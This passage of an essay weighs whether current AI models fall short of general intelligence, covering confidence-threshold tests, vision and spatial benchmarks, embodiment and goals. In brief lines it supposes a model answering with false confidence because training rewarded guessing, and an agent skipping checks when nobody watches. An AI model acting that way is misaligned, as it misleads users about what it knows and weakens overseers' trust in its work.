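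The inability to tell knowledge from guesswork is a better candidate for ruling out general intelligence. Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets can test for this. The tester asks the same questions three times, with instructions to answer only when more than 50%, 75% or 90% sure, and checks whether wrong answers become rarer as the threshold rises. Many people make a similar adjustment in exams that penalize wrong answers. A system that gave the same confident answers at all three thresholds, even with time to think, would lack an ability that adults have and that nearly all careful work requires.

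Argon's results suggest that language models can pass such a test. That makes guessing a narrow shortfall of language models as a class, but not necessarily of every model. GPT-6.2 Astra may detect when it is guessing and answer anyway because training rewarded guessing, or it may not detect it. Its 59% is compatible with either explanation.

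## Do poor vision, the lack of a body or the lack of own goals rule it out?

Nearly every definition of general intelligence counts false answers against a system. Definitions differ much more on whether poor vision, the lack of a body or the lack of its own goals should also count against it. The definition used here, broad ability at about the level of a human adult, leaves open whether that ability has to include seeing, moving and wanting things.

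Hendrycks and colleagues include vision in their list of abilities but leave out motor skills and touch, which they regard as a matter of "actuators or sensors". This distinction is hard to defend, since eyes are sensors too, and their speed domain includes how quickly a system can move a mouse pointer. The list does not include having goals. They define planning as finding steps towards a specific goal, which someone else may have set.

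In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues require neither a body nor autonomy for general intelligence. According to Johnson, they think growing autonomy does not make models more intelligent, though it makes responsible design more urgent.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues include autonomous, goal-directed behaviour in the original standards for AGI, and they count the lack of persistent goals among the central limits of current models. But Legg and Hutter, whose definition they cite, don't require an agent to have its own goals. In their formula, the environment supplies the reward and the agent only has to collect it. Under Brockman's computer-based definition, an AI needs no body, and it needs vision only for what appears on the screen.

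### Easy questions about pictures

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 elementary questions on which leading models still make mistakes. Some are in text and some use pictures. One picture shows mugs of coffee, and the model has to count the ones in front that aren't steaming. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

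The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, so stricter scoring of the same rare errors probably explains much of the drop to 86%.

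Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on these questions than on text. The weakness is still small in absolute terms, since a model that scores 97% gets about 16 of the 544 questions wrong, and if 73% of those involve vision, it misreads about 12 pictures. The exam probably also understates how well models do on easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five slightly older models had got wrong.

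Other benchmarks show a much larger gap. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,876 questions about things anyone can see in an image, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 522 questions about images and short videos to test what people infer from a scene without deliberate thought. Elorian, a company that helped build that benchmark, gives examples in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). One photograph shows a long shelf of law books, and the question is whether two more would fit. They would, in the gaps already there. Another shows horses pulling ploughs, and the question is whether the chains are bearing the load. The chains are taut, so they are. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each got both questions wrong on all three attempts.

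| Benchmark by | What the questions need | People | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Elementary reading, reasoning and seeing | Most people should manage | 96% to 98% on one try |
| Su and colleagues | Counting, reading labels, following lines | All three annotators right on every question | 65.6% within three tries |
| Guo and colleagues | Inferring what a scene implies | 93.1% | 53.6% on one try |

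Su and colleagues chose their questions in a way that exaggerates the gap. They kept only questions that three annotators all answered correctly, then removed the ones that models found easy. The remaining questions show what models see badly rather than how well they see in general. But the scoring raises the models' results, because one right answer in three tries was enough. If Astra had a 30% chance of answering any question correctly on each try, it would score about 66%.

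Counting had the lowest scores among the abilities tested with many questions, and no model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right. Astra scored over 80% on telling similar things apart and on reading charts and other structured images, so its visual abilities are uneven.

The gap that Guo and colleagues found is harder to dismiss. They kept questions whose answers reviewers agreed on, and discarded 85% of the 3,466 that annotators had written, mainly because they were ambiguous or needed only sharp eyesight. Selecting for agreement probably raised the human score a little, but twenty people then answered under the same conditions as the models and beat the best one by almost 40 points. Astra scored 6.6% without the images and videos, so it wasn't guessing from the wording of the questions.

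### Newer models, more reasoning and better tools

Newer models do much better on Guo and colleagues' questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, GPT-6 Sol 31.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 23.5% in version 4.8 to 30.5% in version 5 and 44.6% in version 5.5. The weakness is shrinking, but developers changed several things between these releases, so the gains don't show that model size is the reason.

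Extra reasoning time helped far less. On questions about what is within reach, Astra scored 22% at both medium and maximum effort. On questions about what must have happened earlier, its score fell from 64% to 50% when effort went up one level from high. People answer such questions at a glance, so it makes sense that the models' weakness here doesn't come from too little deliberation.

Tools helped more. Guo and colleagues ran some models inside coding agents, which let them crop, enlarge and re-examine the images. On a subset of 388 questions, this raised Claude Opus 5's score from 31% to 51% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41% to 58%. The best combination, Astra with OpenAI's Codex, reached 59%. The Claude agents typically took 57 to 72 steps per question to find what a person sees immediately.

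More tool use doesn't always raise a model's score much. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images, which they answer using code and image-inspection tools. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher, 60% against 59%. Most adults would find these images hard too, so the benchmark is better evidence about the tools than about general intelligence.

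### Is the fault in the encoding, the data or the reasoning?

A model's vision encoder typically cuts an image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers, which the rest of the model processes much like tokens. If the encoder loses a detail, the model can't recover it by reasoning about those numbers.

Poor reasoning is the least likely cause of these failures. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures by cause and found that 53% came from misjudging something visible, such as an object's size or which way it faced, 41% from missing what the scene implied, and only 5% from faulty logic. The matrix puzzles that Khoja and Hiscott discuss also suggest this, since the best models of 2025 beat most people when the models got the puzzles as text instead of pictures.

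*SeePhys Pro* (2026) repeated that comparison with physics problems in four versions that moved from text towards images. Average accuracy fell from 49.2% to 35.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 74.0% to 46.5%. Several models scored higher than the human group on individual versions, but none was as consistent as the humans across all four.

*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to tell people from programs. Models clicked and dragged accurately, but misperception caused 57.1% of their failures, and the most common mistake was misjudging depth. Even in puzzles that require mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, 35 of 63 failures began with misreading the scene. Gemini 4 Argon failed 56 more attempts than Astra, and misperception accounted for 39 of those extra failures.

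The encoder is probably part of the problem. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer's test in which enlarging ARC puzzles without changing their logic, a difference people would hardly notice, sharply lowered models' scores. The InternVL3 models, whose perception didn't improve as their language part grew, probably shared an encoder. In Guo and colleagues' agent runs, zooming in reduced failures from missed clues from 154 to 110. But failures from mistaking things that overlap in a flat picture for things that touch or line up in space hardly changed, going from 102 to 101, because these errors don't come from a lack of detail.

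The training data may explain those failures. A caption for the ploughing photograph would probably mention horses and a field, but not whether the chains were taut. On questions that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason, although the models came from eight companies. That suggests a shared cause, but it could be the models' design rather than their data, since the companies use similar versions of both. As Su and colleagues point out, only a training experiment can show whether more data would close a gap like this.

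Hu and colleagues found that most spatial errors remained even when the models received the correct earlier answers, so poor spatial judgment seems to be a weakness separate from misreading.

### Impossible videos

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, tested AI with impossible events, as psychologists had tested babies with floating objects. They made realistic videos in which objects either behaved normally or broke one of four rules:

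- objects continue to exist when something hides them
- objects don't change into something else
- objects don't jump from one place to another
- solid objects don't pass through each other

People were almost always right about which videos were possible. Most models scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

More recent scores exist only for specialised video models. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained simple classifiers on these models' internal activity to tell possible from impossible videos, and the classifiers were right 55% to 68% of the time. The 2025 result is out of date, but no one seems to have published a score for a general model such as Astra.

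*PhySimCode* (2026) provides indirect evidence of progress. In its test, models watch a video of a physical event and write a program that simulates it. On ten hard examples, Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and two other recent models did far better than the ten models in the main study. But ten hand-picked examples are a very small sample, and a model could write a good simulation from textbook physics without an intuitive sense of what can't happen.

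### Blindness and spatial understanding

Blind people have general intelligence, so poor vision can't rule it out in a machine. But blind people also understand space. They can feel whether a book will fit into a gap, and they know that a taut chain is pulling something. If models misjudge such things only because they see badly, the weakness is like blindness. If they would make the same mistakes with the information in any form, they lack an understanding of space that blind and sighted adults share. Models' good scores on text versions of these problems suggest that poor vision is the cause, though the relevant details are already singled out in the text. A fairer test would supply only raw measurements, such as the positions and sizes of all the books, and ask whether two more would fit.

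| Test | Verdict on poor vision |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Shortfall: newer models do much better, though extra reasoning time adds little |
| Tools | Shortfall for missed details, unclear for depth |
| Breadth | Serious for work among objects and people, limited for work that arrives as text |
| Cause | Unclear: encoding and data are both likely, and nothing shows that the design rules the ability out |

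### Does understanding need a body?

Some critics think better cameras and more pictures will never be enough, because understanding comes from acting on the world. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that knows words only through other words to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each definition leads to more symbols they can't understand. He argued that some words have to connect to things before any word can mean something. Models that process images have part of that connection, but people also learn what "heavy" and "wobbly" mean by lifting and pushing things.

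A 1963 experiment with kittens supports this view. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for sessions on a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movement carried another round in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to judge depth. Like the riders, today's models have seen an enormous number of pictures without moving through any of the places shown, and depth is also what they misjudge most in *TuringSpace*.

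The comparison has limits. Models without bodies have been getting better at judging scenes, rising from 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 54% with Astra, and nobody has shown that this progress must stop short of the human level. Acting isn't enough by itself either. In *TuringSpace*, models saw the result of each move but misread the results too, and perception errors caused 85 of their 129 failures on the puzzles with this feedback. The walking kittens improved because practice changed their brains, but a model's weights don't change while it plays.

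Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, may never crawl or walk, yet their intelligence is typically normal. This shows that general intelligence doesn't require strength or mobility. They are stronger evidence than the usual example, Stephen Hawking, who had an ordinary childhood of running and handling things before he became ill. But these children do feel touch and gravity, move their eyes and get other people to fetch things, so their case can't show that a mind could develop with no bodily experience at all.

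### General models in robots

Developers can also give a general model a body. Google DeepMind did this in 2025 with Gemini Robotics, a version of Gemini that produces robot movements as well as text. Little evidence has been published on how well the strongest general models of late 2026 control robots, and it concerns judgment more than dexterity.

*LUDIUS* (2026) tests how models behave as robots in everyday situations with people. A simulated resident reacts to what the robot does, mostly with responses the designers wrote in advance. In one part, the designers tell the model which social rules apply, then reverse them. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model passed under the original rules, it also passed under the reversed ones. The models were evidently following the given rules rather than their own assumptions about how people live. Following such rules is useful for a household robot,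 but the result doesn't show whether the robot could carry a full cup across the room.

*TuringSpace* is a little closer to physical work, although it takes place on a screen. In puzzles where models had to move objects and respond to the result, 48 of 63 failures came from misreading the scene. If the same is true of robots, poor vision limits general models in physical work more than the lack of any other part of a body does.

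The four tests hardly apply to the missing body itself. Scaling can't give a model a body. A robot arm would count as a tool if the model could use it for many kinds of work, but the model's failure without the arm isn't evidence about its mind. The result of the breadth test depends entirely on how general intelligence is defined, because a missing body rules out many human jobs but almost no computer-based ones. The cause is a lack of equipment. The tests do apply to understanding the physical world, and the evidence there is the same as for vision. Lacking a body is therefore at most a narrow shortfall, and a definition that counts physical work covers more than intelligence.

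### What "no goals of its own" means

The complaint that a model has no goals can mean that it never starts anything unprompted, that it can't keep to a goal over time, or that it doesn't care what happens, and each of these needs a separate answer.

| Complaint | Ability or design choice? | Which tests apply? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never starts anything | Design choice, though noticing what needs doing is an ability | Tools and cause for starting, all four for noticing | Shortfall for starting, unclear for noticing |
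| It can't keep to a goal | Ability | All four | Shortfall over hours or days, unknown over months |
| It doesn't care about outcomes | Neither, unless caring changes what it does | None | Can't be a disqualifier on an ability-based definition |

A language model usually starts work only when asked because of how it is set up. It computes only when some software calls it, and if that software calls it every hour with the instruction to find and fix faults on a website, the model will start work without anyone asking.

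People can also lose the drive to act on their own. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. Left alone, these patients could sit for hours without doing anything, but when prompted they could do mental tasks roughly as well as other people. They needed a great deal of help in daily life, but they hadn't lost their general intelligence.

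Noticing what needs doing is different, because it takes judgment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that models depend on people to frame tasks for them. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 weakens this objection, but every game there had a goal to find. Someone who runs a shop has to decide which of a dozen problems to solve first, and may find that none is worth solving. Researchers could test this judgment by giving an agent a broad responsibility for a few weeks and comparing the problems it chose with those a competent newcomer chose.

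Keeping a goal over time depends on memory and on catching errors, so the verdicts on weaknesses in those abilities also apply here. For example, an agent that has to finish a project within a budget must still respect the budget at step 500, after the instruction has passed through several summaries. Hendrycks and colleagues include a similar ability under long-term memory, where they expect a system to apply a person's preferences "consistently and unprompted over time".

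A fair test also has to distinguish forgetting a goal from dropping it on request. Developers want an assistant to drop a task when its user cancels it, since one that carried on anyway would be more persistent but less useful. Critics who ask for persistent goals may be asking for something that developers deliberately leave out.

**Caring about outcomes.** Reinforcement learning rewards success, so a trained agent may retry, check its work and change its approach, much as a person who wanted to succeed would. If caring means behaving this way, researchers can measure it like any other ability. If it means that success matters to the system itself, the question is about consciousness, and task scores can't answer it. Skill doesn't always require caring in this second sense, since chess programs play better than any human without it.

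A critic who wants to count a lack of caring among the limits that Quattrociocchi and colleagues call central would have to show that an indifferent system is less reliable or transfers less well between fields. The most plausible link is that people who care about a result check it even when nobody is watching. An agent that skipped such checks would have a real weakness, and its unchecked work would be the evidence.
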